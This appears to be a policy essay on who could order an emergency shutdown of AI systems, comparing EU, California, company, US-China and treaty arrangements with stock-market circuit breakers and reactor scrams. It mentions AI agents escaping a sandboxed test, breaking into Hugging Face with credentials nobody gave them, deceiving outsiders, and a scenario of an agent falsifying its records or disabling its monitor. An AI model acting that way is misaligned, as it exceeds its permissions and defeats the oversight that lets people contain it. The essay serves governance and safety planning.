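Warnings must also reach the people on duty. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. Any government official could write a warning, and the National Security Agency sent it to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent messages. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and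 a half hours to less than one.

An AI agency could run a similar channel for developers and their likely victims. With such a channel, Hugging Face's warning in July could have reached every large developer at once, and the agency would not have needed the power to order a shutdown.

### What the European Commission can already order

The European Union has a working version of this power. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission is more political than the agency proposed for the United States, but it is independent of the AI companies and any single national government.

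Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to do three things:

- comply with its duties under the Act;
- reduce a systemic risk, meaning roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU;
- restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with such a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales. A company that made a fifth of its sales in Europe would lose as much by staying out of that market for 55 days, so it might prefer the fine to a longer withdrawal.

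Several steps normally come before a request. The Commission can demand documents and information by a deadline it sets case by case, and then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model's weights and source code. The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider makes promises in that dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding.

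The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. Under Article 93, a withdrawal or recall needs no such evaluation and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The article sets no deadline for any of the steps, so one cannot tell from the law how long a decision would take.

In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) introduced a faster route. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. By contrast, a provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

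However, the Commission can use the urgent route only if it provisionally finds that the provider has broken the Act, so danger alone is not enough. If a company followed every rule and still lost control of a model, its lawyers could challenge the order. They might also argue that the Commission cannot create such a power through a regulation about how it conducts evaluations and imposes fines.

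The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have done any of these so far.

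The summer's incidents have tested the earlier steps. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' break-ins after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The request became public in mid-October, almost three months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

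Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. One difficulty is that Article 93 concerns models that a company puts on the market, while most of the July agents ran on a model that OpenAI kept for itself. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not have stopped those agents anyway.

### California's plan

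Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It gave state officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including a kill switch for frontier models that independent verifiers would test regularly. Officials also had to consider stationing these verifiers in developers' laboratories and making companies report more kinds of loss of control. The order itself placed no new duties on companies. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that the order revived an idea from a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

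The recommendations, released on 18 November, would let state officials order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Large developers would also have to show they could shut down their models. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

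Giving the company the first chance to act saves time when it cooperates. But the law would need to define a refusal, because a company could reply "we are investigating" for two days without refusing outright, while the agents kept running. The law could set a short deadline and let the state step in if the company had neither paused the system nor shown that the alarm was false by then.

The state would also need to hear about incidents sooner. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, developers must already report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but otherwise they have 15 days. The panel would shorten the 15-day limit to 48 hours. If the 48 hours had run from OpenAI's alert of 27 June, the state would have received a report 12 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the staff on call that day did not think the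 test needed to stop, so they might not have considered the alert reportable.

Verifiers have their own conflict of interest. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories because they want to keep working with them. The panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, so that an auditor's next contract would not depend on the company it was checking.

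A proposed California ballot measure would create a state AI commission that could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. AI companies would help pay for it through fees and annual charges. That would reduce the cost to taxpayers, but the regulator's income would partly depend on the industry it might have to shut down, a dependence Rasser wants to avoid.

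A California agency would have unusual reach for a state body. By the state's own count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency could therefore give orders to the people who control those companies' models, even if the computers running them were elsewhere. Other states and countries would have no say in the decision.

### What companies can do without an order

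OpenAI did not need permission to stop its agents after the alert of 19 July, but it took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping them. Waiting for an outside order would have lengthened the delay, unless the authority had made the company act faster.

The published rules about stopping a model mostly concern planned decisions. Leading developers have safety frameworks, which set thresholds for the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous without stronger safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that reaching a threshold could lead to stricter safeguards, a report to the government or a halt to development. Many of the thresholds were vague. For example, xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores that would trigger a response.

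In the 2025 versions of these frameworks, OpenAI's gave the final say to the chief executive or someone the chief executive had chosen, and the board could reverse the decision. Anthropic's relied on the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Those arrangements make sense when a company has weeks to decide on a release, but in an emergency in the middle of the night, the decision is more likely to fall to whoever is on call.

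OpenAI's new 30-minute limit leaves the decision to a responder, who has to stop the agents if still unsure when the time runs out. Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether its AI monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown, according to Scribner. Its monitoring system can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert staff. METR spent three weeks attacking that system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

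A company may not always be free to stop its own model. In early June President Trump issued a national security memorandum about AI that the armed forces depend on. Officials must ensure that no company can disable such a system without the government's knowledge and approval, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw might therefore have to ask permission before switching the model off for its military users. Some rule like this is reasonable, because soldiers could be in danger if a model stopped without warning, but it needs an exception for emergencies or an official who can answer within minutes.

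### Why a company might wait too long

A company that counts only its own losses would set a higher threshold for a shutdown than society would want. Suppose a needless shutdown would cost the company $50 million and its customers another $50 million, while a needed one would prevent a net loss of $10 billion, of which $500 million would fall on the company. A shutdown is justified once the chance of a real emergency reaches C / (C + L), where C is the cost of a needless shutdown and L is the net loss a needed one would prevent. That threshold is about 1% when everyone's losses are counted and about 9% when only the company's are.

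Legal liability could narrow that gap. If the company expected to pay for half of the $10 billion, its threshold would also fall to about 1%. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, Lost Coast Outpost reported. But no company can pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would do the least to prevent the worst catastrophes.

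Competition gives AI companies a reason not to shut down their own models. A developer that withdraws a model may lose customers to a rival whose model has the same flaw. It may be reluctant to pause even an internal test if a competitor is about to release something better. Reporting a problem with its own product also exposes a company to scrutiny from regulators and lawyers, so staff may be tempted to treat a worrying alert as a technical fault.

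AI companies should not be able to order the shutdown of a rival's product either, since they would gain from it. In June, the warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, which Rasser describes as a competitor, although it was also one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon may have acted responsibly, but an independent agency could have used Amazon's warning as evidence and made its own decision.

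### Amodei's request for a government power

Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed that qualified outsiders test frontier models and that the government be able to block any model that failed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse, according to Just Security.

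A rule for every developer would ease the competitive problem, because a company with a dangerous model would know that its rivals faced the same tests. It would also suit large companies, which can afford the testing more easily than small ones. Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for the June order. Amodei's interest in the rule is a reason to examine its details closely, but the rule could still be a good one.

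However, blocking a release does not stop a system that is already running. A test before release might have caught the weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, because they were already running in a test. Loss of control and automated research, the two dangers on Amodei's list that he links most closely to autonomous systems, can both arise before a company has anything to release. To prevent them, an agency would also need access to internal models.

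### How the holders compare

The table judges each holder by its likely decision time and the four tests of legitimacy.

| | Proposed federal agency | European Commission | California officials, as proposed | The company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Up to 72 hours | Unknown, though an urgent route exists | Unknown, and only after a company refuses | Minutes to hours, if someone is on duty |
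| Lawful authorisation | Needs a new federal law | Yes for models on the EU market, disputed for internal ones | Needs a new state law | Yes, for systems it controls |
| Accountability afterwards | To Congress, with written findings | To the European Parliament | To the governor and legislature | To its board and owners, and to courts if someone sues |
| Review by someone else | Federal courts | EU courts | Probably state courts | None required when it decides to carry on |
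| Acceptance by those affected | Weak abroad | Strongest within the EU | Weak outside California | Customers accepted its terms, but other people did not |

A company's decision to keep a system running after a serious alert is the hardest one for outsiders to examine, because usually only the company's own staff know about it. An agency could require developers to record every serious alert, who reviewed it and why they let the system keep running. It could also require them to send it the records of the most serious alerts within an hour. The agency could then disagree while the system was still running, without having to approve every pause first.

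An American agency would still have trouble winning acceptance abroad. Rasser suggests that allied governments and the United States recognise one another's security evaluations, starting with a ten-member network that CAISI already belongs to. Allies might trust an order more if they could see the evidence behind it, but they would have no vote on whether to give the order.

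## Could an international body order a worldwide shutdown?

No international body can order AI systems to stop running worldwide, and the United States and China have agreed only to talk and to warn each other. The UN Security Council can require governments to act against a threat to peace, but either country could veto the decision. A treaty could create stronger powers, but the most detailed draft so far focuses on preventing the training of dangerous models and would give officials little authority over a model already running.

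### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026 American and Chinese officials proposed a system for flagging AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Within a week, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue about risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two nearly identical announcements. The main difference is that the U.S. government calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

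Neither government has said how the channel would work. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not say who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

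Even a simple telephone line could be useful. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese platform instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American machines and might have taken it for an attack by the US government. US officials could have called to say that it might be an accident and started looking for the agents' owner. But the call would not have obliged anyone to stop the agents.

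Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. A rule about how armies use AI would also not let anyone shut down a system that had escaped from a company.

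Other countries have made a weaker promise to a larger group. On 9 November six governments, including those of France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so an alert might not reach the governments and companies best able to act on it.

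On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Governments could use negotiations on that framework to create a shutdown power, but Guterres cannot create one himself.

### Four possible designs

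One country can already give an order with worldwide effect if its own companies run the models, as the United States did in June. This is the fastest arrangement because it needs no agreement from other countries, but it leaves their models running. Writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Elly Rostoum expects Chinese systems to match Fable 5 within months, and American export controls would not apply to them.

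The United States and China could instead act together, each ordering its own companies to stop. Between them they could reach most of the leading developers, and neither would need legal power over the other's companies. Either could also refuse. The nearly four-fifths of the world's people who live in neither country would have no say.

A standing council would give some of them a seat, but its decisions would take more negotiation. The UN Security Council took about half a day to vote on Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and about a day to vote on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when Russia vetoed the resolution.

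Countries could also create a treaty agency with its own staff and inspectors, as they did for nuclear energy. Its head could order a shutdown without calling a meeting, but only if governments gave up more control in advance than any of the other designs would require.

| Design | Who could block an order | Likely time to decide | Who is bound without a voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, with worldwide effect | No foreign government; its own courts could overturn it later | About a day in June 2026 | Everyone abroad who uses its companies' models |
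| The United States and China together | Either of them | Minutes to send a warning, unknown for two decisions | Every other country |
| Standing council | Any member, if it needs consensus | Half a day to a day when the facts are clear | Countries without a seat |
| Treaty agency | The governments that oversee it | Minutes to hours, if it has staff on duty and the power to act first | Members without a seat on the governing body, and non-members affected by its orders |

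### A draft treaty with a council and an agency

The fullest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), combines a council with an agency. It comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation whose staff think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

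The draft limits how much computing power a developer may use to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. It measures computing power in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
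| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs that use less computing than some models from 2025 did. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because the computing needed to reach a given ability keeps falling, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate they cite. At that rate, a developer who stayed within the limit could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues later estimated the annual gain at about sixfold. To slow such gains, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips.

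### How inspectors would check

Inspectors have to know where the chips are before they can enforce these limits. Within 120 days, each member would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, and keep it in a declared building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. That many chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach the banned level, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

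At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras and measure electricity, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun a sample of the work an operator said its chips had done and check that the results matched. The draft envisages devices inside the chips that would let the council disable the chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that devices secure enough for this would take two to five years to develop.

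If a government suspected a secret site, it could ask for a surprise inspection, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so China or the United States could block any inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues try to make up for this by having each country gather its own intelligence and by protecting whistleblowers.

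### Who decides, and how urgent cases work

The Executive Council would start with only the United States and China, though they could add members. It would decide by consensus. A technical agency would do the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council would appoint for four years and could dismiss. Each Council member could veto the agency's decisions.

If waiting posed a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the computing limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of banned research. The change would last 30 days unless the Council approved an extension. The draft is unclear on whether a single veto could end the change sooner. The agency could also pause a training run, or a whole class of them, if monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour.

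These powers would do little about a finished model. Scher and colleagues accept that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must also control how people run it, and that this would require more intrusive monitoring. Their draft lets people keep using existing models, but it requires operators to turn off chips when the agency cannot verify what the chips are doing. An official might use that clause against a rogue AI agent that was falsifying its records, although the clause is meant to catch secret training.

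This gap matters more now than it did in November 2025, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models that already existed. If governments signed the treaty now, they would need to add a power to shut down systems that are already running.

The process for handling disputes between members would also be too slow for an incident like that one. A government accused of breaking the treaty would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, about twice as long as the July agents spent inside Hugging Face. Scher and colleagues say even five days may be too long.

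### What would happen to states outside the treaty

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries that didn't join. Those countries could still rent monitored chips over the internet, although the draft's commentary says members could cut off that access too. Membership would therefore have a practical benefit, because only countries that accepted inspections could keep and build their own AI chips.

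If any country seemed to be building superintelligence, members could start with sanctions and then take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. One member could act alone on credible evidence, and in an emergency it could skip the milder steps. The Council would review the action afterwards.

The fastest way to stop an uncooperative country under this treaty would therefore be an attack by a single government. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a non-member would not be bound by that promise and might treat an airstrike on a data centre as the start of a war. A country that left the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and members could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence.

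### Building an off switch before agreeing to use it

Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper by the same team proposes that countries first build an "off switch" and decide later whether to use it. The switch would consist of the equipment, laws and institutions needed to shut down dangerous systems and projects.

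There are three arguments for building the switch before a disaster. First, building it could take years, so governments that waited for a disaster would have no switch to use when it came. Second, a government that doubts AI will cause human extinction may still want the switch against terrorists or destabilising weapons. Third, once the switch exists, countries could begin with a short pause after an alarming incident and use that time to negotiate a longer one.

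MIRI calls it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to halt a potentially catastrophic technology. Many people might agree in principle but find the practical requirements harder to accept. An off switch that covered China and the United States would probably need foreign inspectors and registers of chips, which make up much of the burden of the treaty itself. A government opposed to a halt might also fear that building the switch would make a halt more likely.

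Each country could start by finding its own large clusters and checking that its companies can shut down their models, neither of which requires foreign cooperation. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the largest data centres within days or weeks. Their staged plan also calls for secure communication between American and Chinese officials early on. The channel announced in September would fit that plan, although neither government has endorsed the later stages.

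### An alert from one leader to the others

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a shutdown process that would not need a council. A world leader who had evidence that a system was catastrophically dangerous would tell other leaders how much computing power had been used to train it. They would all then shut down any system trained with close to that amount.

Using the computing level would spare investigators from having to establish which other models had the same dangerous ability, which could take weeks. Each leader would also give orders only in their own country, so one refusal would not prevent the others from acting. But the computing level would become less reliable as training grew more efficient, because a newer model could reach the same ability with much less computing and stay below the level, while older, harmless models above it were shut down.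 The leaders would also need to know how much computing their companies had used.

ControlAI also suggests drills, for example a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months, with penalties for countries that do not take part. Users would lose only ten minutes of service a year, though hospitals would need to prepare. Meeting the schedule would be demanding, since Anthropic took more than four and a half hours to cut off its users in June. Drills would show which companies could comply quickly, but not whether leaders would believe a real warning.

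### When one veto could be fatal

If two rival governments had to agree, a shutdown could come too late or never happen. The table shows the effect of this requirement, assuming the American and Chinese leaders were as quick, accurate and independent as the officials in the earlier model.

| Rule | Average wait if both approve | False orders | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 30 minutes | 1% | 36% |
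| Either can order a stop | 10 minutes | 19% | 4% |

If harm doubled every five minutes, it would grow fourfold by the time the first leader decided and 64-fold by the time both had. The real figures are unknown, and the leaders, as rivals, might refuse to order a shutdown for political reasons even if both believed the alarm.

The Director-General's 30-day power is one reply to this objection, since the Director-General could act before the governments agree. The power would have to cover running models, and the treaty would have to stop one country's veto from cancelling an order in its first hours. A government that feared a long shutdown might accept a short one on those terms.

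Scher and colleagues' notes on how to discourage countries from leaving the treaty contain a more radical reply. The United States and China could each install a kill switch in the other's chip clusters that could permanently shut them off. That would remove the veto, but a permanent shutdown would be a poor response to an uncertain alarm, and either side could cripple the other's AI industry on the eve of a war. A temporary version would be safer but would still require each country to trust its rival with its computers.

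Governments could also avoid the veto by acting separately. If the United States stopped American models while China hesitated, some of the danger would remain, but less than if neither acted. This works best when the dangerous system runs in only one country and worst when copies have spread to both.

### Would the other side believe the warning?

A government that receives a warning may suspect a trick, since a shutdown would cost its companies money and let their rivals catch up. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust among the obstacles to the alert system. Bessent showed this mistrust in the interview where he described the Shenzhen agreement, saying that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

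A suspicious leader might still have reason to order a shutdown. Suppose Xi thought nine out of ten American warnings were false. Shutting down would still be the better choice if a needed shutdown would prevent more than nine times the loss that a needless one would cause. But if the Americans knew he would reason that way, they could send false warnings to slow Chinese companies down.

The best answer to that problem is to ensure that a false warning would harm its sender. A government could shut down its own comparable models before asking others to do the same. It should also send technical evidence that the other side can test for itself. In the MIRI draft, the agency would pass everything it learned to both governments unfiltered, so that neither had to rely on the other's summary.

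The planned US-China channel may raise less of this suspicion. As Bessent described it, each side would warn the other about incidents involving its own models, and a government has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure by one of its companies. But it may have strong reasons to hide a real one, or may not know about it. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

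### Could somebody capture a worldwide power?

Governments and companies would have reason to seek control of an authority that could stop AI everywhere. A powerful government might pressure the authority's staff to shut down a rival's models, or a large company might persuade them to judge a competitor's product dangerous. A hacker who stole the authority's credentials might be able to order a shutdown without the staff's involvement.

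Consensus would give the United States and China some protection against each other, but it would not protect a French or Indian developer if the two countries decided to keep AI to themselves. Under the MIRI draft, the two countries could amend the treaty by agreeing with each other, while other members could only make recommendations. The two could also invite selected countries to join a discussion, but not to vote.

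Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world. This argument is persuasive only to people who think such a system is likely. It also doesn't rule out smaller abuses, such as using safety rules to protect American and Chinese companies from competition.

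The agency would be less dangerous if it could order a temporary stop but had no right to run the models itself, copy their weights or decide which company could supply replacements. An independent court could review its orders, and countries outside the Council could elect some of the judges. Scher and colleagues also suggest shared control, a narrow scope and openness as safeguards. The two most powerful members could still ignore a ruling, but they would have to do so in public.

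### How Europeans read the June order

The June 2026 order showed Europeans what a worldwide shutdown could be like if they had no say in it. Within hours, many called it a kill switch. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* collects reactions from French politicians who otherwise agree on little. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative, warned that a nation dependent on others for technology could be unplugged overnight. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of a "digital colony". The MP Philippe Latombe said the order proved wrong those who had claimed that Washington would never disrupt digital services in Europe.

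Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thinks they misread the American government's aim. In his view, officials wanted the models offline for everyone, and the wording about foreigners probably followed from export law. He sees some irony in the anger, because Europe has long supported actions like restricting a model whose safeguards may have failed.

Christakis does not defend how Washington acted. The order's wording would have let an American criminal keep using the models but not a French expert protecting a hospital. The government did not consult its allies or give them notice. He also cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading.

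In an article for CEPA, Rostoum writes that the United States has shown it can unilaterally use access to AI as a tool of foreign policy, with immediate effect worldwide, and that allies who rely on American models have no meaningful recourse.

Christakis is writing mainly about intentions and Rostoum about power, so they disagree less than it seems. The available evidence supports Christakis on intentions. But a future president could send a similar letter to punish one country, and that country would have no more say than France had in June.

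### Giving people abroad a voice

Some of Christakis's opponents concluded that Europe would be better off without such models. He thinks this is bad advice for now, because European banks and hospitals could use the models to find security flaws before attackers do. As long as these institutions depend on foreign models, they have a stake in how foreign governments use their power to stop those models.

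Consulting dozens of countries before an urgent shutdown would take too long, but it would be much easier afterwards, while the models stayed off. In June, the US government could have notified its allies when it sent the letter, shown their security agencies the evidence over the weekend, and asked them within a few days whether the models should stay off. None of this would have delayed the shutdown, and British or French experts might have noticed sooner that the evidence was weak.

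A law could turn such courtesy into a right by letting allied governments, and foreign hospitals or companies that suffer serious harm, ask the court reviewing the order to end or narrow it. American politicians might object to giving foreigners that right in a national security case, but the judge could see secret evidence in private, and the order could stay in force until the ruling.

That would still leave the first decision to one government. People abroad might tolerate this for a few days if they had good reason to expect a fair hearing afterwards. They would have less reason to tolerate it from a rival power, and neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to accept the other's shutdown order without first seeing the evidence.

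## How much can be decided before the emergency?

A legislature can decide much about an emergency shutdown in advance, including who may order it, what signs justify it and how long it may last. An official can then act at once, and a court or a larger group can review the decision afterwards. How well this works depends on how precisely people can describe the danger beforehand. Operators of stock exchanges and nuclear plants can describe their dangers so precisely that automatic systems halt trading or shut down the reactor.

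### Circuit breakers on the stock market

US exchanges halt all share trading when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. Falls of 7% and 13% each stop trading for 15 minutes, unless they happen in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next day. A computer checks the index every second, and nobody has to approve the halt.

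These circuit breakers stopped the market four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On 16 March the index crossed the 7% line one second after the market opened. Each halt covered more than 9,000 shares and funds. The MWCB Working Group, made up of the exchanges and several trading firms, concluded in its *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the halts appeared to calm the market and did no harm. However, the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

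One exchange, the futures market CME, still relied on its staff to stop trading by hand. They did so about a minute after each automatic halt, when they heard about it on a conference call that was already open. A person can evidently carry out a stop within a minute or so if they are already on the call and have nothing left to decide.

A much shorter pause may have helped during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell about 9% in 13 minutes, which was not enough to trigger the circuit breaker, set at 10%. But at about 2:45 p.m. CME's computers paused trading in its main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, because the price had dropped 5% very quickly. CME Group (2010) said the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME was praising its own system, and one event can't prove that the pause caused the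 recovery. The pause also didn't stop share trading, and some shares sold for a penny that day.

### Automatic reactor shutdown

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications*, each nuclear reactor has safety limits on the measurements that matter most for keeping radioactivity contained. Automatic devices must correct a problem before the reactor passes a limit. If the reactor passes one anyway, the operator must shut it down.

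In Westinghouse-designed reactors, two separate electronic systems monitor the instruments, and either can cut power to the mechanism that holds up the control rods, according to Idaho National Laboratory. The rods then drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction. This takes a few seconds, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, which adds that reactors have several sensors so that one faulty sensor doesn't cause a needless shutdown.

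The rods fall when the current stops, so losing power shuts the reactor down. Mark Nitzberg suggested a similar arrangement for AI to Hall. Each chip in a data centre would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. An official could order a shutdown just by stopping the messages, and the order would take about a minute to transmit and carry out. However, a broken transmitter could also switch off every chip that depended on it.

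### The missing measurement

Stock market circuit breakers and automatic reactor shutdowns both depend on an agreed number. Traders who disagree about whether a 7% fall is dangerous can still agree that it has happened. Nobody has a comparable measure of how far an AI system has slipped out of human control. An adversarial AI system might also falsify its own readings, which a reactor cannot do.

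The threshold doesn't have to be right from the start. The stock exchanges have several times changed how far the market must fall to trigger the first trading halt, partly in response to mistakes.

| In force from | Fall that triggered the first halt | Why the exchanges changed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points on the Dow, then about 12% | They came to think it too high |
| 1997 | 350 points, then about 5.4% | It halted trading that October after a fall of only 4.5% |
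| 1998 | 10% | It missed the crash of May 2010 |
| 2012 | 7% | They had not changed it by 2021 |

The 1997 halt was in effect a false alarm. Staff of the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found that the Dow had fallen as far in percentage terms on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little sign that buyers had run out. The threshold had also become easier to reach, because the market had risen since January and 350 points was now a smaller percentage. A trigger based on a fixed amount of training computation would have a similar problem, since the same amount would produce a more capable model as training became more efficient.

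An AI authority could revise its triggers in the same way, but it would need false alarms and missed alarms to learn from. The crash that the triggers missed in 2010 lasted minutes, and prices recovered the same afternoon. If an AI authority's triggers missed a loss of control, it might have no chance to revise them afterward.

### A duty officer with a written list

No single number measures the danger, but some warning signs are plain facts, such as whether an agent has reached the internet from a test that allows no connection. A law could list such facts and let an official act on them through advance delegation, which gives a named official or an automatic trigger the authority, before an emergency, to act without asking again. The minister or agency holding the power would delegate it in writing to whichever trained officer was on duty.

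The delegation could pair each trigger with a limited measure. The table gives an illustration, using incidents from 2026 where there are any.

| Written trigger | What the officer could order alone | Where it might have applied |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet from a test that allows no access | Stop the test | OpenAI's agents on 26 May |
| An agent uses passwords or keys that nobody gave it | Cancel them and suspend the agent | The intrusion into Hugging Face |
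| An agent deceives outsiders or sends them malicious code | Suspend the agent and warn the recipients | The British AI Security Institute's test in late July |
| A model's weights leave the developer's network without permission | Pause the model and block further transfers | No published case of a model doing this itself |
| Monitoring fails, or two independent records disagree | Suspend the agents that nobody can monitor | The Brown scenario of an agent that falsifies its records |

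OpenAI's case shows how a written trigger could help. A team there noticed the agents in late May, but no rule required anyone to stop the tests. A government duty officer could have stopped the tests only if OpenAI had also been required to report the event.

The last trigger is based on nuclear regulation. If the instruments that detect serious damage to a reactor's cooling system fall below the required standard, the operator must shut the reactor down or apply an approved remedy. A similar rule for AI would stop a system from gaining time by disabling its monitor, but it would not help if the system fooled every monitor in the same way.

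The menu should leave out anything drastic or permanent, such as cutting a data centre's power, stopping every frontier model or deleting weights. Those decisions can wait for a minister or a larger group, because the officer can usually contain the immediate problem with a milder measure. For a danger that is not on the list, such as the June jailbreak, the officer might be allowed only to slow the model or restrict some accounts while calling for a decision.

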